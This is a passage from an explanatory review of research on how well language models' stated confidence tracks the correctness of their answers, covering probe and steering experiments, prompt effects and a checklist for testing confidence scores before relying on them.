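However, stated confidence was a better guide to correctness than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could get token probabilities. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, its AUROC was 0.70, against 0.54 for token probability. By the time a model has finished reasoning, it may put nearly all its probability on one option, even if its reasoning was doubtful. Someone using a reasoning model might therefore have no better signal from a single answer than the stated confidence, even though it predicts the model's decisions better than it predicts correctness.

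This also makes the rival explanation harder to rule out for reasoning models. Ruling it out requires a good measure of the evidence, and token probability is a poor one in these models. After Kumaran removed the effects of token probability and correctness from the ratings, the ratings kept a median of 87% of their power to predict abstention. Some of that remaining power could still come from evidence that neither measure captured.

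### What steering and probes show

Models seem to have some internal signal of confidence that affects what they do, whatever their stated confidence reflects. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 trivia questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its token probability from the first round predicted which questions it would skip far better than measures of the question's difficulty or topic.

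To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers averaged Gemma 3 27B's internal activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. They then steered the model by shifting its activations along this direction as it answered 500 other questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence.

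Steering Gemma 3's confidence barely changed its accuracy. The answers it still gave were right 59% of the time when it was steered toward low confidence and 54% when it was steered toward high confidence. This internal signal controls how often the model answers, but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

To build the direction, Kumaran and colleagues sorted questions by how far the probability of the best option exceeded the probability of abstaining. The direction therefore probably includes abstention itself as well as confidence, which makes the method somewhat circular. Kumaran's later experiment partly avoids this. Kumaran derived the direction from the ratings, which Gemma 4 gave before anyone had mentioned abstaining, and removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. Pushing Gemma 4 toward low stated confidence still made it abstain more.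 Pushing it toward high stated confidence had less effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained to begin with. A direction specific to token probability also changed abstention, so the decision to abstain seems to depend on both signals. But the evidence for the part specific to stated confidence comes from one model and 200 test questions.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations from just after it answered, before it received the prompt about abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. Results for Gemma 3 27B were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64.

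Some of this contrast is to be expected. A model's decision to abstain depends only on the model and its prompt, so the information needed to predict it is available in principle. Whether an answer is right also depends on the world, so if a model never learned who won a prize in 2010, its activations may contain nothing to show that its guess is wrong.

At the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had processed the options or its answer, the probe for abstention reached only 0.68. So most of what the later probe picked up arose during that processing, and can't have come from the question's topic alone.

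### The same answer from a user

If a model's stated confidence depended only on the evidence for an answer, it would be the same no matter who gave the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this with six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They presented each of a question's four options twice, once as the model's own reply and once in the user's message, and each time asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

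The models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in the same answers presented as a user's. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage, 27 when they chose from seven labels, and 16 when the researchers used the method of Kadavath and colleagues, which measures the probability a model assigns to "true". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11, 22 and 8 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for the same answers presented as a user's.

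The evidence account alone doesn't easily explain this result, but the readiness account fits it well. Chatbots' usual tendency to agree with their users doesn't explain it, because that would have raised confidence in the user's answers. But the user's message in this experiment only contained an answer, with no argument for it, so it may have done little to trigger that tendency.

A reasonable inference could explain part of the difference. If a model usually picks the right option, its choice of an option is evidence for that option. The inference fails here because the researchers wrote the answers presented as the model's own, and at least three in four were wrong. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, which can shift a model's stated confidence. One referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

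Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. This improved calibration on MMLU by up to 26 points on average, depending on the method. The main test exaggerates the benefit, because three-quarters of the answers were wrong and anything that lowers confidence would have improved calibration. On an open-ended version of MMLU, presenting answers as the user's still lowered expected calibration error by 6 to 18 points. The approach is therefore worth trying, but it changes how the model reports its confidence without giving it new information about the answer.

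### Tracing the figure to training texts

The imitation account makes a claim about training, so one way to test it is to look for the texts that taught a model to state its confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried this with OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data, and with a version of Llama whose later training data is public. Their method has three steps:

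1. Search the training data for the ten texts most similar in wording to the question and the model's answer, and the ten most similar to the request for confidence and the model's reply to it.
2. Estimate each text's influence. This involves calculating how training on the text would change the model, and how similar that change is to the one that would make the model's exchange about its confidence more likely.
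3. Compare every text from the first group with every text from the second, and count how often each group has the greater influence.

The score is the number of comparisons won by texts about the subject divided by the number won by texts that merely resembled the talk about confidence. In OLMo2-13B it was 0.78, so texts about the subject won about 44% of the comparisons. In the smaller OLMo2-7B it was 1.42, and texts about the subject won 59%.

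Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. On a question about Foxy Brown's musical genre, one of the strongest influences on an older OLMo model was a text about confidence, not music. The scores were also higher on questions that a model answered correctly, as we would expect if stated confidence partly reflects what the model has learned about the subject.

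But the scores are only weak evidence for imitation. A split of 44 to 56 is not far from even, and the two OLMo2 models fall on opposite sides. The method also doesn't isolate the confidence figure well. It estimates influence on the whole exchange, including the question and the answer, and when the researchers left the figure out, the score for OLMo2-13B only changed from 0.78 to 0.75. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the score is poor evidence about the figure itself.

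Some of Kumaran's results are better evidence that habit plays a part. When Gemma 4 had to rate its confidence in its MMLU-Pro answers as a number, it wrote "100" in 292 of 296 valid replies, although only 60% of those answers were right. When it chose among labels instead, its ratings varied and predicted its decisions well. So Gemma 4 had information about how firmly it would hold to each answer, but its habit of writing "100" kept that information out of the number.

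No single account fits all of these results. A model's stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones a little better than chance. It tracks the model's readiness to commit to an answer more closely than it tracks correctness, and habit can override both. The readiness account has the most support so far, but much of that support comes from one research group and from quiz questions, and none of these experiments included practical questions such as those about a lease or a drug.

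### Epistemic access

The steering experiments suggest that models can detect their own state of knowledge to some degree, which is the first half of epistemic access. Something in them works like confidence, and changing it changes whether they answer. Stated confidence is at best a partial report of this internal signal. In Gemma 4, the probe predicted abstention better than all three outward signals combined (0.94 against about 0.82), so the model's activations contained information about its coming decision that its ratings and token probabilities did not.

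The probe predicted correctness much less well, and its 0.66 was no better than the three outward signals combined. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that activations in Gemma 3 just before it answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. They conclude that the model's decisions to abstain did not rely on privileged access to whether its answers were right. These were simple probes at single points in two models, and better methods might find more. But present evidence does not support the view that the model internally identifies its wrong answers and fails to report them.

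The same group had earlier suggested that models can detect errors using information missing from the output probabilities. Their evidence was that stated confidence predicted abstention independently of token probability. Kumaran's later analysis makes this suggestion less likely for the models that don't reason, since the part of stated confidence independent of token probability was almost unrelated to correctness.

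Even accurate confidence figures may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones on similar questions. Suppose a model bases its stated confidence only on how common a drug is, as Model B might have done in the earlier example. It gets 45 of 50 questions about common drugs right and 25 of 50 about rare ones. If it states 90% for every common drug and 50% for every rare one, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.74, the same AUROC as GPT-4o's token probability on SimpleQA. But it states 90% for the five wrong answers about common drugs as well as for the 45 right ones.

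Recognizing hard kinds of question probably contributed little to Kumaran's SimpleQA results. A probe for correctness that used only the question scored 0.53, barely better than chance. A model's accuracy may vary far more across the subjects that real advice covers, so its confidence figures could look much better there even if it had no more access to its own errors.

### Training a better report

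Even if models learned to report their confidence badly, developers could train them to report it better. Lin and colleagues had some success with this in 2022, and in later work, fine-tuning made small models' hedges follow their uncertainty more closely.

Training affects a model's confidence, but so far it has often made that confidence less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The ECE of the token probabilities rose by 13 points on average, and using the chat format added almost 3 more. Stated confidence also became less well calibrated. When the researchers asked about all four options, the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B's percentages rose from 0.17 before this training to 0.41 after it, in the chat format.

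Leng and colleagues (2025) identify one likely cause of this overconfidence. Developers often train chat models with a second model that scores their replies, and these scoring models tend to give higher scores to replies that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. If this is the cause, changing how the scoring model rates replies should help. Luo and colleagues (2025) instead correct the chat model using the original text predictor's probabilities, which are better calibrated. Their method doesn't need a set of correct answers.

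How much training can improve a model's stated confidence depends on what it teaches. When a model learns from correct and incorrect answers, the easiest thing to learn may be which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Its stated confidence would then be accurate on similar questions but could be inaccurate on new ones. A model that learns to report how often it would repeat an answer will still state high confidence in mistakes it always repeats.

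Training the report alone also can't add information that the model doesn't have. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's labels had an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness and its token probabilities had 0.74, so its labels have room to improve. Gemma 4's labels scored 0.53 on the same questions, but the probe of its activations reached only 0.66. A report that matched the probe perfectly would still rank a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time.

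Kumaran suggests that training should target the internal state behind both the rating and the decision, and tie that state more closely to correctness. The experiment doesn't test this, but it provides a way to check such training. If the training has worked, the AUROC for correctness should rise. A smaller gap alone would not be enough evidence, because a model that began to abstain at random would also have one.

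## How the prompt changes the stated confidence

Anyone can change a model's prompt, even though few developers can retrain the model. Suppose the tenant's chatbot tells him he has 30 days to answer the eviction case. He could ask how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100, offer it a choice between "fairly confident" and "mostly guessing", or ask for the chance that it is wrong. He could also scold it for an earlier mistake before asking. None of this changes the deadline on his summons, so the stated confidence should stay about the same if it measures how likely the 30-day answer is to be right.

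A new prompt can change the chatbot's answer as well as its stated confidence, and a different answer may justify a different confidence. To isolate the effect on confidence, some researchers fix the answer and ask only for a new rating. Others ask for the answer and rating in one reply, so the ratings may change partly because the answers do.

### A score, a label or a decision to pass

Ghosh and colleagues compared three ways of asking for confidence. They used five models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 500 questions from each of six sets on general knowledge and mathematics. The three formats were:

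- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

If all three formats drew on the same underlying confidence, they should put the questions in roughly the same order. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that a rank correlation of at least 0.60 would count as agreement. None of the three pairs came close:

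| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The numerical ratings agreed least with the other formats, partly because they hardly varied. Of the 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Ratings that are nearly all the same barely rank the questions, which pushes any correlation toward zero.

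The models' decisions to pass show the problem with these numbers more clearly. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it an average of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points. That is positive whenever p is above two-thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure would always answer. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more, about 3,500 in all.

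Passing was often the better choice, since only 28% of the answers were right on the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues could compare all their confidence signals. But small models may also be bad at applying a scoring rule, so a pass is an imperfect measure of a model's confidence. The slightly negative correlation also calls for caution because it is a single figure for the whole experiment. If one model states 100 for everything and passes often, while another states 90 and seldom passes, the combined correlation can be negative even if each model is consistent.

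Like the tiny models, the much larger Gemma 4 tended to write "100" when asked for a number, though its labels varied. A developer who sees only high scores should try labels before concluding that the model can't express doubt.

But numeric scores sometimes work better than labels. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question from eight tasks 16 times. A plain majority vote among the answers was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence labels raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

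They attribute the gain to the finer scale, which produced more varied weights. But the numbers' advantage could also come from larger differences in weight, since a score of 10 counted ten times as much as a score of 1, while the most confident label counted only three times as much as the least confident one. Either way, this model's numbers carried some useful information, which the Qwen models' numbers mostly lacked.

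### Example scores

A developer who wants replies in a fixed format often puts worked examples in the prompt. If those examples include confidence scores, the model may copy the scores.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 30 open models to give an answer and rate it from 0 to 10 in the same reply. For models without chat training, the prompt began with two solved questions, each with a score unrelated to the question's difficulty. One prompt, for instance, gave a score of 5 for picking out one humorous misspelling of a film title and 6 for picking out another.

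To choose the two example scores, the researchers tried different pairs on three models and three tasks. When both examples had the same score, the models' own ratings bunched together and followed token probability less closely. A very high example score pushed the ratings up to between 8 and 10. Scores that were close but not identical, such as 5 and 6, worked best.

So the "95%" in a reply may come from a sample reply that the developer wrote to show where the percentage goes. The user can't see that sample and would have no reason to suspect it.

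Even with the chosen scores, stated confidence correlated only weakly with token probability for individual answers, averaging 0.135 across the eight classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed list of answers. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both signals for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. Combinations with higher token probabilities tended to have higher ratings as well, but someone deciding which of a model's answers to check needs ratings that separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones within the same task.

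Getting a model to use more of the rating scale may help a developer rank its answers without making a rating of 70% correspond to a 70% probability. In a regression over 363 combinations, more varied ratings went with a higher correlation between the ratings and the token probabilities, but also with a larger average distance between them.

### Praise, criticism and irrelevant text

Zhang and colleagues tested whether praising or scolding a model, as people often do with chatbots, changes its stated confidence. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and all eight classification tasks, and put a short remark at the start of the prompt. Some remarks were critical, such as a claim that the model's earlier responses were totally wrong. Others called the model a genius, and some were irrelevant, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. In a separate version, they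 asked the model to make its stated confidence reflect its internal probabilities.

| Text added to the prompt | Average rating (0 to 10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request to reflect internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark significantly raised the ratings and lowered the correlation. The request to reflect internal probabilities had no significant effect on either.

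Zhang and colleagues conclude that tone can inflate stated confidence, but much of the effect may come from putting any unrelated text before the examples, whatever its tone. Praise may inflate confidence through its tone. Criticism should lower confidence if tone is what matters, but it raised the models' ratings, and irrelevant remarks raised them slightly more.

The rise in the ratings was also small, at less than 0.4 points out of ten. The fall in correlation is more worrying, since praise and criticism each roughly halved it. But the models gave their answers and ratings together, so the remarks may also have changed the answers or their token probabilities. Judging by their names, the models also appear to have had no chat training, and a chatbot that has learned to respond to users' moods might react differently to praise.

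The failed request told the models to use the probabilities from their final layer, but nothing in the experiment shows that a model can read those probabilities and write them down. If it can't, the instruction would change its stated confidence only by accident.

### The same answer after different prompts

The prompt also affects the token probabilities that researchers compare with stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026) measured this effect in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They asked five open chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade as right or wrong fixed, and measured the answer's token probability after several different prompts.

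| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.57 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.72 |
| The original prompt, which also asks for a probability | 0.76 |

Stated confidence never changed, so its AUROC was 0.70 throughout. It therefore looks clearly better than token probability if researchers measure token probability with the bare question, and somewhat worse if they use the prompt that produced the answer. The average token probability also rose from 0.15 with the bare question to 0.73 with the original prompt. These differences between prompts may help explain why published comparisons of the two signals disagree.

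The problem is much smaller for multiple-choice questions. When the models saw the options and replied with a letter, changing the prompt shifted the AUROC comparison by only 0.04 on average, and the same signal had the higher AUROC under both prompts. Kumaran's finding that token probability usually predicted correctness better than stated confidence came from multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, so this objection probably doesn't undermine it.

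Asking for a confidence rating can change the token probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the request from one of their prompts, the average token probability in models without chat training rose from 0.57 to 0.62, but accuracy stayed the same. In chat models, dropping the request had no significant effect.

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, which adds a lot of text to the prompt. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) asked four commercial models 783 factual questions with and without web search. Search made the answers more accurate, but Kale reports that it also made the models systematically overconfident. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

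These figures don't fit together. Kale reports that Sonnet 4.6 was right on 86.8% of the questions with search. Stated confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 13.2 points on average, well below the reported 21. GPT-5's figures have the same problem. Search also changed many of the answers, so even reliable figures wouldn't isolate its effect on the confidence ratings. These results therefore can't establish whether search results make a model overconfident, which is an important question for advice.

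### Two correct names and one plausible mistake

The prompt also includes the answer that the model rates, and Kim and Kang tested how much the ratings depend on that answer. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and had the model fill in only the probability. As a check, they supplied each model's own answers again, and its average confidence changed by at most 0.022.

The models' confidence in a correct answer depended on how the answer was written. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models were 11 points more confident in the standard form than in the first alternative. The difference disappeared when the two forms were identical. If the same holds for drug names, a model could be more confident in "acetaminophen" than in "paracetamol", another name for the same drug.

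The models may have favored the wording they would have used themselves. When they had answered correctly on their own, they used the standard form 77% of the time and the first alternative 18%. This fits the view that stated confidence partly reflects how readily a model gives an answer.

Stated confidence was only slightly lower for plausible wrong answers than for correct ones. For each question, Kim and Kang compared the confidence ratings for the standard correct answer and a wrong answer that another model had given. The correct answer was rated only 5.6 points higher on average. It had the higher rating in 32% of pairs, the same rating in 46% and a lower one in 22%. With ties counted as half, the ratings identified the correct answer 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

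The models did give low ratings to answers that made no sense, averaging only 18% for answers taken from a different question. But the tenant needs the rating to distinguish between plausible deadlines for answering a lawsuit, such as 30 days and 5 days, and a chatbot might rate those almost the same.

When a model had answered wrongly on its own, it was about as confident in its mistake as in the correct answer. Its confidence in its own mistake was 4.4 points higher than in another model's mistake. Kim and Kang never told the models who had written an answer, but they placed each answer where the model's own reply would go. This placement may have had an effect like the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when they presented answers as the model's own.

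These results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.70 for the same models' stated confidence. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so ratings can score well by following difficulty alone, as in the earlier example of common and rare drugs. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that based its confidence only on each question's difficulty. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, yet always gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence.

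### When rewording changes little

Xia and colleagues also provide the best evidence that small changes to a prompt hardly matter. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and open models of up to 123 billion parameters, with ten versions of the instruction to answer. Some versions differed only slightly, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they compared the model's confidence only across versions that produced answers with the same meaning.

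Stated confidence barely changed across the versions of the prompt. Its standard deviation averaged 0.01 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 0.02 on PopQA. A developer who tidies up the instructions should therefore expect little change on average. Some questions could still change a lot. The average would also be 0.01 if confidence stayed the same on 95 questions in 100 and had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the other five.

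Stated confidence can also be stable without being informative, as when a model always says "90%". Xia and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and measured how much more the ratings differed between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest one. This extra difference averaged only 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA. Some of these answers deserved similar ratings, since two different answers can both be wrong. But together with the results from supplied answers, these small differences suggest that stated confidence often stays the same because it depends more on the question than on the answer.

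Kale reports "high consistency" between prompts for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 randomly chosen questions. Both are much stronger than most of the models above, so this is evidence that not every model's ratings are as unstable as those of the small Qwen models. But consistency between prompts doesn't show that the ratings are right, and a second test would be useful given the problems with Kale's other figures.

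*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of two commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Both were asked the same 100 TriviaQA questions, one of which was dropped because its answer was disputed. When the models gave a confidence along with each answer, it separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5. Kumaran's models scored between 0.51 and 0.68 when they answered without reasoning.

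These figures are high, but they are based on only nine mistakes by DeepSeek Flash and eight by Sonnet 5. Each of DeepSeek's mistakes accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so the score would have been 0.11 lower if one of them had come with the highest confidence in the set instead of the lowest.

Meyer and colleagues then held the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in a separate call, using an original wording and two alternatives. In one alternative, they asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability of being wrong and subtracted it from 1.

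| Model | New wording | Average change | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Right, from 0 to 100 | 0.084 | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being wrong | 0.043 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Right, from 0 to 100 | 0.053 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being wrong | 0.066 | 6 of 99 |

The ratings still ranked the answers well after rewording. Sonnet 5's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909, while asking for a score from 0 to 100 raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944. With so few mistakes, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The crossings matter more in practice, because a service that showed answers rated 0.8 or higher and sent the rest to a human would handle 4 to 9 answers in every 100 differently depending on which of two equivalent wordings it used.

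For DeepSeek Flash, the timing of the request mattered even more than the wording. Its ECE was 0.029 when it gave its confidence with the answer and 0.133 when the researchers asked afterwards. When asked afterwards, it gave an average confidence of 78%, although it was right 91% of the time. Its average must have been at least 88% when it gave its confidence with the answer, so the separate request lowered it by at least 10 points. Timing made much less difference to Sonnet 5.

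Part of the good result comes from careful marking. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had counted as wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. One had been marked wrong because it said "Hazell" and the expected answer was "James Hazell". A correct answer that a model rates at 95% looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong. Kim and Kang also relied on automatic matching, so some of the overconfidence in their results could come from correct answers marked wrong. However, Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked right still make the models look better than they are.

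In this study, asking each question three more times and checking whether the answers agreed was a worse guide to correctness than stated confidence. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Sonnet 5, partly because three extra replies allow only four possible scores. All three replies also repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. In the small Qwen models, however, agreement among ten replies separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did.

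### Why the results differ

The size of the change in the prompt probably explains much of the difference between these results. Confidence hardly moved when researchers reworded the instruction to answer. It moved by 4 to 8 points when they reworded the request for confidence, and the ratings no longer kept their order when they switched between a number, a label and a decision. Choosing whether to pass also depends on points and penalties, so we shouldn't expect it to match a rating as closely as two ratings match each other.

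Model size might also explain the inconsistency, since the least consistent ratings came from models of at most 7 billion parameters. But no experiment here tested small and large models on the same set of formats and reported their results separately. Some of the eleven models that barely reacted to new instructions had 7 billion parameters, so not every prompt change makes small models unstable. Xia and colleagues found only a mild and uneven improvement with size.

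In the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, ratings followed token probability more closely as model size increased, but only before chat training. In chat models, the relationship stayed flat or weakened with size. The correlation was also sometimes weaker in newer models, falling from 0.34 in Qwen2.5 to 0.22 in Qwen3 as the ratings became less varied.

The questions may matter as much as the models. DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 got more than nine in ten right, and when a model knows almost everything in a set, the few questions it doesn't know may be easy to spot. Stated confidence may also work better on TriviaQA than on some other datasets. Zhang and colleagues compared ratings with semantic entropy in ten chat models and found correlations of 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA, but only −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage.

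In their broader test of difficulty, ratings tended to follow token probability more closely on easier tasks, but the trend across the eight tasks was not statistically reliable. Difficulty also affects how many answers cross a cutoff. On harder questions, more of a model's ratings might lie near 0.8, and the same change in wording would then push more of them across the cutoff.

The tenant's conversation differs from these experiments in several ways. Kim and Kang list commercial models, long answers, conversations with several turns and reasoning before the answer as conditions still to be tested. Ghosh and colleagues say their comparison of formats needs repeating on other model families. Meyer and colleagues did not evaluate medical or legal decisions, and their one test of longer text was tiny. In that test, DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about 20 people. Its average confidence was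 83% for the five claims that Wikipedia contradicted and 92% for those that Wikipedia supported.

Kim and Kang recommend choosing any confidence cutoff with the prompt the system will use. A developer who chose 80% with one system prompt has no good reason to keep that cutoff after adding examples, switching from labels to numbers, or asking for the rating in a separate call.

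## Testing stated confidence before relying on it

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. Its pharmacists can't read every reply, so the chain wants to send them only the replies that the chatbot states less than 90% confidence in and let the rest go straight to customers. Whether that is safe depends on how often the replies with a stated confidence of 90% or higher are wrong. That error rate can vary with the model, the prompt and the subject, so the chain has to run its own test rather than rely on published studies.

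| Step | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect questions from the intended use, with agreed right answers | The test questions are easier or tidier than real ones |
| 2. Fix the model version, settings and prompt | Nobody can say exactly which system produced the scores |
| 3. Check the spread of scores | Nearly all the scores are the same |
| 4. Measure calibration and discrimination | Scores are far from accuracy, or wrong answers score as high as right ones |
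| 5. Repeat with reworded prompts | Many replies move across the cutoff |
| 6. Count errors among high-confidence replies | Errors are too common, or there are too few replies to tell |
| 7. Compare with a baseline that sees only the type of question | The baseline does as well as the scores |
| 8. Check the labels | Experts overturn many of the marks |
| 9. Repeat after every model update | The chain relies on results from an older model |

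### Real questions and a fixed system

The chain should draw its test questions at random from those customers have asked, including the badly worded ones. Pharmacists should write down the right answers before they see the chatbot's. Exam questions are easier to get, but a model's stated confidence can look excellent on one set of questions and poor on another.

A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on one task and exceed it on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, a quiz about charts. It was right 97.1% of the time and stated an average confidence of 97.9%. On 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, each asked three times, it was right only 82.9% of the time, but its average confidence was 98.5%.

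The folder in the second task held only the documents needed for the answer. When Sánchez added the irrelevant documents that a real folder would contain, accuracy fell for all six models tested, by 4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chain should therefore test a chatbot that searches a drug database on the whole database, not just the relevant pages.

Next, the chain should record the exact model version, the settings and the full prompt, and keep them the same throughout the test. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives a dated version for every model. But *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) lists one model only as "Gemini 2.5", a name that covers several models.

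Test results depend on a model's settings as well as its version. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a question before answering. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

A prompt for confidence should specify the quantity the chain will use, such as the chance that a reply is right. Boie and colleagues told models to rate "the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning definitely certain. That wording mixes up certainty and uncertainty, and it doesn't specify a probability.

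The chain also has to decide in advance how to count refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each one with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. At the chain, a refused question would go to a pharmacist anyway, so reporting the number of refusals separately is simpler.

### The spread of the scores

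The chain can check the spread of scores before anyone has marked a reply, by counting how many replies got each score. GPT-5.6 Sol rated all 123 of its answers about the financial documents between 90 and 100, although 21 of them were wrong. A cutoff at 90 would have sent none of those errors to a human. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely on the same questions.

Older models often bunch their scores too. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. GPT-4o mini rated 84.0% of its answers a 9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 70.9% a 9, and Grok 4 rated 69.2% a 10.

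A model that gives nearly the same confidence score every time will probably fail the later steps, so the chain should try a different format, such as labels, before it pays pharmacists to mark hundreds of replies. Such scores could still be useful if the few low ones fell on wrong answers.

Another check that needs no marking is to ask the same question many times and see whether the confidence figures for the different answers add up to more than 100%, as they did when models rated every option of a multiple-choice question. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tried this with 16 replies per question from a Qwen reasoning model, and the totals averaged about 600%. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.83 for answer agreement.

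### Calibration and discrimination

Once pharmacists have marked the replies, the chain can calculate both ECE and AUROC. The ultrasound study by Han and colleagues shows how much the two can conflict. They had four models answer each of 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean teaching site 20 times, stating their confidence as a percentage each time. They compared the confidence stated in the first reply with the share of the 20 replies that gave the most common answer. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share of the replies by the average confidence stated for it. If 12 of 20 replies choose A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 48%.

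| Model | Accuracy, first reply | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer agreement | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence would be more useful than Gemini 3 Pro's for choosing which replies a pharmacist should read, even though Claude's scores were much too high and had a worse expected calibration error (ECE). Claude's scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while Gemini's did so barely better than chance.

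The combined score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, but Han and colleagues devised it after seeing the data, and its lead over answer agreement is small compared with the margins of error. It also had a lower ECE than stated confidence for all four models, but this is weaker evidence in its favor because multiplying two percentages can only lower them, which helps any overconfident model. The score is also slow to compute, since ten replies from GPT-5 to a single case took 16 minutes on average.

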